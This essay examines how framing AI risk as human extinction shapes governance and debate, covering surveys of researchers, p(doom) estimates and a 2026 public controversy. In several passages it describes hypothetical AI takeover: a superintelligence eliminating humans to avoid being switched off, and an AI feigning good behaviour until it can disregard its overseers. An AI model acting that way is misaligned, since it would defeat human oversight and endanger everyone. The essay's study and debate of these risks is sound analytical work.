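# Framing AI Risk as a Threat of Human Extinction: Effects on Governance and Debate

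## What it means to say that AI threatens the human species

Extinction framing presents the risk from advanced AI mainly as a danger that the human species will cease to exist. The idea behind it goes back at least to 1863, when the novelist Samuel Butler alluded to machines dominating humanity. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) traces it from Butler through the mathematicians Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In 2002, Bostrom warned that people might give the first superintelligence (an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) goals that lead it to annihilate humankind. For two decades, the people who worried about this were mainly specialists.

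The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, published on 30 May 2023, made headlines around the world. In a single sentence, it calls for making the risk of extinction from AI a "global priority", as pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers to whole societies should be. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, signed it. So did the heads of three companies developing the technology: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not, as the center pointed out in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The organisers thought that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks. In an online announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, they hoped to move the subject further into the "Overton window", the range of opinions that people can state in public without embarrassment.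 Because it is so short, the statement does not explain how AI would cause extinction or define the word.

The warning spread further in 2025. In September, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, put the claim in its starkest form in the title of their book about superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In October, the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed "safely and controllably". According to *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the signatories again included Hinton and Bengio, along with the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan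 Rice, and Prince Harry. The call is only partly an example of extinction framing, because its text does not mention extinction, and Hardin's list of the dangers puts extinction last, after lost jobs and lost liberties. The warning of extinction was back in the news in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic.

Experts generally worry about two ways AI could kill everyone, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*. One is misuse, in which people use a very capable system to make, say, a biological weapon. The other is loss of control, and the usual argument for it has two premises. The first is that an AI could combine any level of intelligence with almost any final goal, so great intelligence doesn't guarantee decent aims. The second is that almost any final goal gives a system reason to protect itself and acquire resources. In Bostrom's example, which Kasirzadeh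 retells, a superintelligence with the task of making paperclips eliminates humans without malice, because they might switch it off and because their bodies contain usable material. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), written at MIRI, calls loss of control the default outcome of building superintelligence soon, and adds war between great powers and a permanent global dictatorship to the list of catastrophes. The two premises explain why a badly aimed superintelligence would be dangerous, but they don't establish that anyone will build one or that its aims would be bad.

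### What a frame is

In communication research, to frame a problem is to select some aspects of it and make them stand out. Willamette University's *Selection and Salience (Entman)* quotes the communication scholar Robert Entman, who adds that this selection promotes a particular definition of the problem, an account of its causes, a moral judgment or a remedy. Two people may agree on every fact about AI and still frame it differently. Someone who describes AI mainly as a tool for fraud directs attention to criminals and careless companies, which makes consumer protection the natural remedy. Someone who describes it mainly as a threat to the species directs attention to the building of superintelligence, and the natural remedy is then to restrict that work.

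Researchers use "framing" for two things, which Cacciatore, Scheufele and Iyengar distinguish. In equivalence framing a speaker presents the same information in different words. *Equivalence and emphasis frames* gives the example of saying that two-thirds of voters favour a policy or that one-third oppose it. In emphasis framing the speaker changes the content by choosing which facts to stress. "A 10 percent chance that AI kills us all" and "a 90 percent chance that it doesn't" are equivalence frames, but extinction framing as a whole is an emphasis frame. If readers react more strongly to a warning about extinction than to an article about biased hiring software, the experimenter can't attribute the difference to wording, because the two texts describe different dangers. Every emphasis frame is selective, so selectivity alone is a weak objection to extinction framing. One has to ask whether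 the danger is real and what the speaker leaves out.

### Extinction, catastrophe and disempowerment

Most people understand human extinction as the death of the last member of *Homo sapiens*. Bostrom's 2013 definition of existential catastrophe, which Kasirzadeh quotes, doesn't mention *Homo sapiens*. It instead covers any event in which "Earth-originating intelligent life" dies out too early, or in which it survives but loses, drastically and for good, its potential to develop in desirable ways.

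The omission is deliberate, and the philosopher Hilary Greaves defends something close to it. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) considers the obvious proposal that an existential catastrophe is the extinction of the human species, and finds it both too broad and too narrow. It is too broad because our species will end at some point whatever we do, if only because the universe will run down, so at most *premature* extinction could be the catastrophe. Even then, if our descendants evolved into a new species, or other beings took our place, that need not be a catastrophe "from the impartial point of view", provided the newcomers were intelligent and sentient as we are. The proposal is too narrow because a great deal could go permanently wrong while humans survive. A nuclear war might leave survivors at subsistence level who never rebuild, or a totalitarian regime might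 take lasting control of the world. The claim about replacement depends on taking the impartial point of view. A person who cares about humans in particular, as one cares about one's own family, has no reason yet to accept that the newcomers would do just as well.

A large-scale catastrophe is less severe than an existential one because humanity could recover from it. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom gives the examples of a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style empire that lasts a decade. He calls such risks "endurable" but insists that they would be horrible.

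The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99 percent of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. Most people see a larger difference between the first two. Parfit saw a larger difference between the last two, because only the death of everyone prevents all future generations from existing. Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, explains the disagreement by separating Going Extinct, the process in which people suffer and die, from Being Extinct, the state that follows. If only the process matters, extinction differs from other disasters only in being the largest possible. If the state matters too, extinction is a different kind of disaster, and preventing it might take priority over saving many lives now. People who warn of extinction may have either view in mind.

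Disempowerment is the outcome in which humans survive but permanently lose control over their future. It does not require a hostile machine. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues argue that ordinary incentives could erode human influence over the systems societies depend on, without any single breakthrough in AI, and that this could amount to an existential catastrophe. The term is not always used this way. In the Center for AI Safety's 2023 release, its director, Dan Hendrycks, listed disempowerment and misinformation among AI's "immediate" risks, separately from the threat to human existence.

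### Sudden and slow routes

These terms all describe outcomes, but Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher who signed the 2023 statement, distinguishes two routes to existential catastrophe. On the decisive hypothesis, the catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by a superintelligence. On the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken the systems that keep a society going, until a further shock causes a collapse from which the society can't recover.

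Kasirzadeh illustrates the slow route with a scenario set in 2040. Deepfakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals have turned household devices into networks that attack power grids. Governments watch everyone, trust has largely disappeared, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. A healthy society could survive any one of these. The danger comes from their interaction, because damage in the economy spreads to politics, which then damages the economy further. If this is right, present harms (the damage AI already does or is about to do) and existential risk are not separate subjects, because today's harms could be the early part of the catastrophe.

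The scenario is an illustration, not evidence that the harms would compound in this way. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) also points out that gradual accounts, including those of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues, assume that AI will keep improving without interruption while humans lose control. This is a strong assumption, because a society with failing markets and power grids might not be able to keep building better AI.

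### Four cases

The notions come apart once we apply them to particular futures.

| Case | Human extinction? | Disempowerment? | Existential catastrophe, by Bostrom's 2013 definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills everyone | Yes | No, since nobody survives | Yes, unless the AI goes on to create a good future |
| Humans live on without power | No | Yes | Yes, if a good future is no longer possible |
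| Humans choose to have no more children while conscious AIs flourish | Yes | No | Perhaps not |
| Unconscious machines replace us | Yes | No, since nobody survives | Yes, on most views of what makes a future good |

Suppose an AI kills everyone and then covers the planet in paperclips. Earth-originating intelligence would survive, because the AI is itself an intelligence that originated on Earth. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, points out that if "humanity" means Earth-originating intelligent life, as it does for Bostrom, the killing of eight billion people would not be "human extinction". It would still be an existential catastrophe, because a planet of paperclips is not a desirable development. But if the same AI went on to found a splendid civilization, the killing, however terrible, would not count as an existential catastrophe on a strict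 reading of the definition.

If humans survive but lose power, the number of people alive does not measure what has been lost. In *‘Humanity’*, the philosopher Finneron-Burns imagines people so dependent on technology that they lose their intelligence, and with it art, science and complex language. They still belong to *Homo sapiens*, but many of us would hesitate to say that humanity had survived. A future in which AIs govern well and people live pleasantly as their wards is harder to judge. Whether humanity would have lost its potential depends on how much self-government is worth, and Bostrom's wording does not settle the question. Barnett and Scher doubt that this situation would last, because they think an AI that disempowers humanity in pursuit of its own goals will probably also cause extinction.

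Voluntary childlessness is the most awkward case. Torres describes a superintelligence that persuades everyone that having children is wrong, so the species dies out over 120 years. If the persuasion is honest, nobody dies early or acts under duress, so a person who cares only about Going Extinct has no complaint. But the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes" because of all the happiness that would never exist. If a flourishing population of conscious AIs succeeded us, that happiness would exist after all. Intelligent life would continue, perhaps with more potential than before, and by Bostrom's definition there may have been no catastrophe. Humanity in particular would still be lost, along with its friendships, songs and jokes. The arguments for accepting AI successors centre on whether that loss counts against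 the outcome, and how much.

Most people who would accept conscious machines as successors would regard a future of unconscious ones as empty, even if they built the same cities and did the same science. Greaves's best extinction-based definition requires "sentient" life for this reason, although Greaves allows an exception because unconscious machines might themselves create large numbers of beings with good lives. A future with unconscious machines could look exactly like one with conscious AIs, and there is no agreed test for telling them apart.

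In *AI and the threat of "human extinction"* (2023), an opinion article for Salon, Émile Torres distinguishes three kinds of extinction. *Terminal* extinction is the disappearance of our species, *final* extinction is its disappearance without any successor, and *normative* extinction is its replacement by successors who lack something essential, such as consciousness. Torres argues that many prominent people who warn of extinction care only about the final and normative kinds, and would be content to see *Homo sapiens* disappear if the right beings took over.

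The accusation has some textual support. Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill have used "human" to include non-biological descendants of comparable moral status. But the accusation is weaker as an account of what the signatories meant in May 2023. Torres concedes that not all of them share the outlook in question, and the sentence they signed doesn't define its terms, so their outlook can't be inferred from it. Most of these warnings also describe an AI with the wrong goals killing everyone, which would be a disaster under both the narrow and the broad definition. Signatories who held different definitions would disagree only about cases in which worthwhile successors replaced humans.

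Numerical forecasts are ambiguous in the same way. A person's p(doom) is the probability they give to AI causing extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Axios notes that some speakers mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control. Two researchers who both answer "10 percent" may therefore be forecasting different outcomes in the table.

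## What AI researchers' extinction estimates say, and how researchers dispute them

The best-known evidence on what AI researchers believe about extinction is a survey from autumn 2023. A team led by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, wrote to around 20,000 people who had recently published in six leading AI venues, and 2,778 answered. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the results for several versions of the extinction question, which the team used to test how much the wording affected the answers. Each respondent got one of the first three versions below, chosen at random. Nearly all also got the fourth, which assumes that "high-level machine intelligence" (machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers) will exist at some point.

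| What respondents gave a probability for | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| High-level machine intelligence has "extremely bad" long-run effects, such as human extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

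The means are higher than the medians because a minority gave very high numbers. In the third row, people asked about extinction from losing control of AI gave higher answers than people asked about extinction from AI by any route, even though the first is only one form of the second and so can't be more probable. The same thing happened in 2022. Perhaps naming a mechanism makes the outcome easier to imagine. Answers about dates were just as sensitive to the wording of the question. Respondents asked to name the year by which high-level machine intelligence would have a 50 percent chance of existing put it 17 years away. When the team instead named the years and asked for probabilities, the answers implied 34 years.

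Grace and colleagues conclude that even the aggregate answer to any one question is not an accurate guide, and they note that their respondents are experts in AI, not forecasting. They also cite an extreme case from Karger and colleagues (2023), who asked college graduates about existential risk from AI. Those who first saw the odds of some unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, gave answers nearly a million times lower than the others. In *FAQ*, a later defence of the survey, Grace doubts that the AI researchers made an error of this size, reasoning that someone whose real guess is one in a million would type 0 or 1, not 5.

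Many critics suspect that worried researchers were more likely to take part. Only 15 percent of those contacted did, but the invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk. Grace also found that the median among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines was also 5 percent. This is a good answer to the suspicion, but if people who have hardly considered a question give the same number as everyone else, the number may not contain much information.

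Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and regretted it. He complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the survey encouraged speculation about extinction "without specifying by which mechanism" it would happen. Grace concedes that nobody can tell how much of the 5 percent is literal extinction and how much is disempowerment, and thinks the share for literal extinction may be low. The survey does show that the worry was not confined to a fringe, since between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the question, gave such outcomes at least a 10 percent chance.

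### Surveys and panels since 2023

Grace's team repeated the survey in 2024 but had not published the results when the *FAQ* appeared. Without those results, anyone who says researchers have become more or less worried has to compare different groups who answered different questions.

In 2025, O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed about 50 percent more researchers, though according to Grace only 4 percent of those invited responded. They used open-ended questions, and only 3 percent of researchers worried about an apocalypse, if the headline of Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) is accurate. The two results are compatible, because a person may think extinction is 5 percent likely and still write about disinformation when asked what worries them.

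The estimates depend far more on who is asked than on how the question is worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of around 50 percent among the audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard, where the organisers asked almost the same question. The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* found a median of 25 percent among 59 people at a meeting of AI safety leaders in February 2026. One reader of the survey commented that people who don't find the problem pressing are unlikely to become AI safety leaders.

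In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, ran a tournament for experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events. According to Hadshar, experts gave a 3 percent chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and superforecasters gave 0.38 percent. For a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, experts gave 12 percent and superforecasters 2.13 percent. In May and June 2026, the institute asked a new panel about a catastrophe of that size. Its report, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, puts the median expert's estimate at 2 percent by 2100 if AI progress is slow, and 10 percent if AI can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks by 2030.

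These figures don't show that experts have come to fear mass death more since 2022, although the panels differ and the newer estimates are conditional. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that experts did raise their forecasts of AI's importance. Among those who answered in both 2025 and 2026, the mean forecast for 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale of technological impact. They may still be underestimating the speed of progress. In spring 2026 the median expert expected that by the end of the year the best AI would complete, with 80 percent reliability, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model was already at 3.1 hours on 8 May. If the fast scenario is more likely, the 10 percent estimate is the more relevant of the two.

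Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) report much more alarming numbers in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. In late 2025 they asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks over three anonymous rounds, in which the experts could read each other's reasons and revise their answers. For 18 of the risks, the panel gave at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe within five years, assuming that companies and governments carry on as before. The figure for AI with dangerous capabilities was 21.5 percent. These are not estimates of extinction, because the study defined "catastrophe" as, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage, and a single bad hurricane can do that much damage.

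### Why experts disagree

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, examined the beliefs behind experts' risk estimates. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and 111 responded. Their answers fell into two clusters. People in one cluster see AI as a controllable tool. They believe that future systems will have no goals of their own and that we can always turn them off if they behave badly. People in the other cluster see AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself. The beliefs that separate the clusters correspond closely to the premises of the argument for loss of control, so the experts disagree about the premises themselves and not just about how to weigh them.

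The two clusters differed in what they knew. Sixty-three percent of respondents had never heard of, or had only heard of, "instrumental convergence", the specialists' name for the premise about self-protection and acquiring resources. (Field writes in the abstract that only 21 percent had heard of it, which is hard to reconcile with the table of results.) The least concerned were also the least familiar with such ideas, and Field infers that safety researchers should explain their concepts better. But concern could instead lead to familiarity, since people who already find the danger plausible are more likely to read about it. The most concerned knew slightly less about practical machine learning. Only 9 percent of the sample, about ten people, were safety researchers, and Field reached most of them through a safety fellowship.

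Seventy-seven percent of Field's experts agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so a good number evidently believe both.

### What a stated 10 percent is

A researcher who gives a 10 percent chance of extinction is reporting a degree of belief. They are about as confident of extinction as they would be of drawing the only black ball from an urn of ten. An insurer can base a driver's 10 percent chance of an accident this year on the records of thousands of similar drivers, but there is no record of civilizations that built superintelligence to provide a base rate for extinction. Later events can hardly correct the estimate either. If humanity is still here in 2036, the risk could still have been 1 percent, 10 percent or even 50 percent.

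Individual estimates range from near zero to near 100 percent. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9 percent and Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, at less than 0.01 percent. It puts Geoffrey Hinton's estimate at 10 to 20 percent, while *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) puts it at about 50 percent. According to Axios, Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives such a figure is "really just making a wild guess".

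In a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should give these numbers no weight. They consider three ways of estimating the probability.

Inductive estimation, the method insurers use, needs a reference class, a set of past events similar enough to the one in question. For human extinction from AI, the class could be species that humans have driven extinct, which makes the danger look large, or earlier technologies that people feared, which makes it look small. There is no neutral way to choose between them.

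Deductive estimation starts from a theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids even though no large one has struck in recorded history, because they can count the objects and calculate what an impact would do. No theory of AI and society allows a comparable calculation. *The Economics of p(doom)* breaks the risk into four component probabilities, but has to fill them in with "rough numerical guesses" and declines to make a prediction.

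The remaining method is subjective estimation, in which people simply judge. We trust a weather forecaster's judgement because we can check that it rains on about a tenth of the days for which she said 10 percent. But a good record on ordinary questions is little evidence of skill with very rare events. Distinguishing a forecaster who is right to say 1 percent from one who is right to say 0.1 percent would require hundreds of similar cases, and for extinction there are none. A result published after the essay supports this part of its argument. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the experts and superforecasters who took part in 2022 did about equally well on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Their records therefore give no reason to prefer either group's estimate of the risk of extinction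 from AI, on which they had differed eightfold.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they could reasonably accept, and that a guess expressed as a number is not such a reason. They favour measures that would be worth taking whether the risk is high or low.

One reply is that governments routinely act on expert judgement. They cannot use past frequencies to estimate the probability of a nuclear war between great powers or the collapse of a rival state, but they still have to decide how much to spend on deterrence. Grace argues that every policy implicitly depends on a guess about the future. If officials ignore the guesses of well-informed people, they will rely on their own without admitting it.

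Simple arithmetic supports this reply. Suppose a restriction on AI would halve the risk of catastrophe but impose losses on society equal to one-hundredth of what the catastrophe would destroy. In expected value, the restriction is worthwhile if the risk is above 2 percent. A government that rejects it is acting as if the risk were lower than that, even if nobody has estimated it. Narayanan and Kapoor can avoid this problem for inexpensive measures with other benefits, such as better security at AI companies, because these are worth adopting at almost any probability of catastrophe, but they can't avoid it for expensive measures. Requiring better evidence before adopting an expensive restriction is a defensible way to assign the burden of proof, but in practice it amounts to treating the risk as low.

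Still, the reply shows only that we can't avoid betting, not that 10 percent is a good basis for the bet. The surveys can't settle a decision that depends on whether the risk is 1 percent or 10. Pointing to the size of the loss doesn't help either. If the loss counts as infinite, any probability above zero justifies any sacrifice, and the estimates no longer matter.

### Scepticism about the danger itself

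A researcher can distrust the extinction estimates and still think the danger is serious, but others dispute the extinction scenario itself. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), Blake Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI scientists write that one species drives another extinct by competing with it for resources, hunting or overconsuming it, or altering its environment. They argue that none of these described AI at the time. AI systems did not compete with us for resources, because we supply their electricity, chips and cables. A superintelligence, they argue, would presumably recognise this dependence and keep us alive. It could do without us only once machines ran the whole economy, from mining to chip-making, and getting there would take a long time and offer many "natural checkpoints" at which humans could step in.

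The argument from dependence has some merit, but that dependence protects us only while we remain necessary. Companies have commercial reasons to automate mines and factories whether or not an AI wants them to, and a checkpoint helps only if people are willing to stop there. Richards and colleagues grant that a rogue superintelligence could cause human extinction, but they argue that this is too unlikely to rank with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority.

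Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) is the fullest statement of the sceptical view. By "normal" they mean that AI is like electricity and the internet, which transformed society but took decades to do it because businesses and institutions adapt much more slowly than inventors invent. They also distinguish a system's capability from its power, arguing that it can harm the world only as far as people give it access, which they can limit with familiar tools such as audits, monitoring and permissions. In response to the thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips turns everyone into them, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a system that took its orders so literally would fail at small jobs long before anyone trusted it with large ones.

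That answer works well against a machine that follows instructions too literally, but less well against one that understands what its overseers want and behaves well until it has enough power to disregard them. Perhaps the main technical question between the two sides is whether ordinary testing could detect such a system. The other question is how fast companies will adopt AI. If they hand over large decisions to it within a few years instead of a few decades, there won't be time for the slow feedback the view relies on. Neither point shows that extinction is likely, but researchers can gather evidence on both as AI spreads, so they are a better subject for argument than the percentages.

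### September 2026

These disputes had mostly stayed among specialists until 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent about three years in AI research, first at OpenAI and then for about four months at Anthropic. He wrote that the companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

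Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, replied that his former colleague Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He personally put the chance at more than 10 percent within the next decade, an estimate that became famous. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence, which means making sure it has the right goals. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, then wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", possibly within a few years, and that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. Newport quotes both posts in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*.

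Paul Christiano added his support on 9 September, as he took up a safety role at OpenAI. His support carried some weight because he had long expected AI to advance gradually and to be made safe. Now, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026), he saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". If that happened, he wrote, "most people could die". Unlike Hubinger, Christiano warned of loss of control, with deaths as a possible consequence, and gave no percentage for either. Hinton told the BBC that 10 percent seemed "a not unreasonable estimate".

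Coxon's post had over 110 million views when Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* appeared, and more than 150 million by 10 September, according to *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026). Constantin also cites a Wired estimate that his posts reached over 100 million people. X counts a view each time it displays a post, so the view count is not the number of people who saw it. Some readers suspected the post was marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock-market listing, though Coxon said he had left two months before his shares would have vested.

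Cal Newport, a computer scientist, objected that "AI" was the wrong name for the danger. Newport argues that Hubinger must have meant a program that repeatedly prompts a language model for the next action and then carries it out. Millions of programmers use such agents without alarm. The agents become hazardous when developers give them hacking tools, remove the model's safeguards, put few or no limits on their actions and leave them running unsupervised for days. Newport therefore thinks the companies should stop building that kind of agent, which they could do with almost no loss of revenue. In a second essay, *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport states flatly that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot create superintelligence.

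Newport and Coxon are closer than the tone suggests, because both want the companies to stop racing toward more autonomous systems. They disagree about whether such agents could grow into a superintelligence. On this point, the first essay offers little more than the remark that language models' abilities are "more jagged and limited" than press releases imply. That is not very reassuring, since an agent that is bad at many things can still be dangerous at the ones it does well. Axios also notes that AI had made large advances in autonomy, hacking and AI research itself over the previous year.

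In *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, Sebastian Benthall (2026) asks for a deductive estimate of the risk, which nobody has. Risk analysts often treat a risk as the product of the probability of a hazard, the value of what is exposed to it, and how vulnerable the exposed thing is. Benthall finds the warnings vague on all three. If the fear is that someone uses AI to design a virus, the hazard is the virus, and virologists are the people who know whether it could kill everyone. If the fear is that AI dominates us, we need to know who would supply its energy and components, and how easily humans could sabotage them. Benthall also asks what would count as "similarly bad" to human extinction.

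The demand for a mechanism is fair, and is similar to van Erven's complaint about the survey. The conclusion that the alarm shouldn't centre on AI is weaker. Benthall reasons that if a supervirus is feasible, somebody will invent it eventually, and AI only brings the date forward. But the conclusion depends on how much sooner the virus would arrive. If AI brings it forward by a few months, Benthall is right that we should spend our effort on public health and on laws against making such viruses. If AI brings it forward by fifty years, AI is most of the problem, because we could have used that time to prepare defences.

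### What listeners took the numbers to mean

News coverage changed Hubinger's estimate. The headline of *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon* (Chen, 2026) attributes the figure to Coxon and shortens the time frame from a decade to about four years. The headline of CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) is more faithful but still ambiguous, since a 10 percent chance that AI *could* kill everyone is a weaker claim than a 10 percent chance that it *will*. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) reports below the headline that Hubinger considered current risks low and that the 10 percent applied "without proper safeguards". The post that Newport quotes omits this important condition.

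Specialists make similar mistakes. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what share of panelists would later say that the world most resembled a scenario of rapid AI progress. The average expert answered 23 percent. The institute's report presented this figure as the probability of rapid progress, and the institute corrected it only after readers objected, according to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

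Even people who got the figure right could understand it in two ways. Axios suggests that inside a lab, 10 percent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. To outsiders, it sounds like Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Forlini (2026), writing in Fortune, complained that Coxon's post left people anxious and with no idea what to do. The Boeing comparison is misleading about the evidence, because an aircraft engineer's figure would rest on tests and past crashes, and a listener who assumes that Hubinger's does too will overrate the evidence behind it. But the comparison is fair in that people who sincerely believe there is a 10 percent chance that everyone will die have the same reason to stop, or to explain why they are continuing, whether the figure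 came from crash records or a hunch.

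## The case that an extinction framing helps governance

Supporters of extinction framing think governments will manage AI better if they keep the possibility of extinction in view, even though nobody can yet show whether the risk is 1 percent or 10. They argue that the loss would be immense, that there would be no second try, that candour about the risk is valuable, and that rival states share an interest in surviving.

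### The size of the loss

A 1 percent chance that AI kills all of the roughly 8 billion people alive amounts to 80 million expected deaths, about the toll of the Second World War. This figure is an average over a 99 percent chance that the disaster never happens and a 1 percent chance that it kills everyone, not a prediction that 80 million people will die.

The argument from stakes has three premises: there is a real, though perhaps small, chance that AI will kill everyone; the importance of a risk is roughly its probability multiplied by the loss; and governments can reduce this risk at a cost well below the expected loss. If all three are true, extinction from AI deserves more attention than most risks that are far more likely. The framing matters because an official who hears only about "harm" or "disruption" has no reason to count the loss as 8 billion deaths. The argument depends only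 on those deaths, so even someone who would be happy for AIs to succeed us one day can accept it.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) makes a similar calculation in dollars. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. Spread over two decades, that could justify spending 5 percent of GDP a year. By comparison, the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP in lost activity to deal with Covid-19, which carried a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. Jones's fuller model supports spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year in most scenarios, even with no weight given to future generations. But the right amount depends on the third premise, and nobody knows how much a given amount of spending would reduce the risk.

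The worry is that even a tiny probability would demand action if the possible loss were large enough. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which an unarmed mugger promises you an astronomical reward tomorrow if you hand over your wallet today. A government that reasoned this way would let whoever described the biggest disaster set its priorities.

How serious extinction risk is depends on whom we count. If we count only people now alive, the loss is at most about eight billion lives, and a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction comes to eight expected deaths, too few to dominate a government's budget. If we add, say, ten thousand trillion people who might live later, the same chance comes to 10 million expected deaths and outweighs nearly everything a government does. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*,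 say that the argument from future generations "overshoots" for this reason. They say democratic governments can't base policy on it because that would require extreme sacrifices from people now alive. They argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes, even without counting future generations.

The philosopher Huw Price (2024) makes a more modest argument from the stakes in *Big bang, low bar*. The more disastrous a failure would be, Price argues, the more improbable it must be before we can safely ignore it. Price's target is a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and attend to present risks. If the editors are wrong to dismiss the danger, everyone could die, whereas if the worriers are wrong, some effort is wasted. Price concludes that the burden of proof falls on those who want to set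 the concern aside. Price rejects the charge of Pascal's mugging because the probabilities people claim for AI are "very far from tiny". Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that those probabilities are guesses, but without reliable estimates nobody can be confident that the risk is negligible either.

Price suggests aviation's accident rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from species-threatening AI. With around 100,000 commercial flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, that rate is about one accident per 10 million flights. The comparison is loose because AI development has no unit that corresponds to a flight, and one in 10 million per year is a different standard from one in 10 million per model. But even if we relaxed the limit to one in 10,000, the median answer in Grace's survey, 5 percent, would be 500 times that limit.

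Price's principle is a test for when to take a danger seriously. A government that accepts all of this could respond cheaply, by funding research and testing without banning anything. An expensive remedy needs a further argument that it would work and wouldn't do more damage than it prevents. That argument is especially important because securitization, in which leaders invoke survival to win acceptance for extraordinary measures, has its own dangers.

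### No second try

Governments usually learn how to regulate a technology from its accidents. *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) points out that early aircraft inspections developed into today's strict airworthiness rules over decades of learning from failures. When the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven, a commission investigated. NASA's managers had said they aimed for a one-in-100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the real figure at about one in 100. Nobody would be left to investigate an extinction, so safeguards against it have to work the first time, and lawmakers must adopt them before they have seen the disaster. Supporters of extinction framing conclude that somebody has to describe that disaster to lawmakers in advance.

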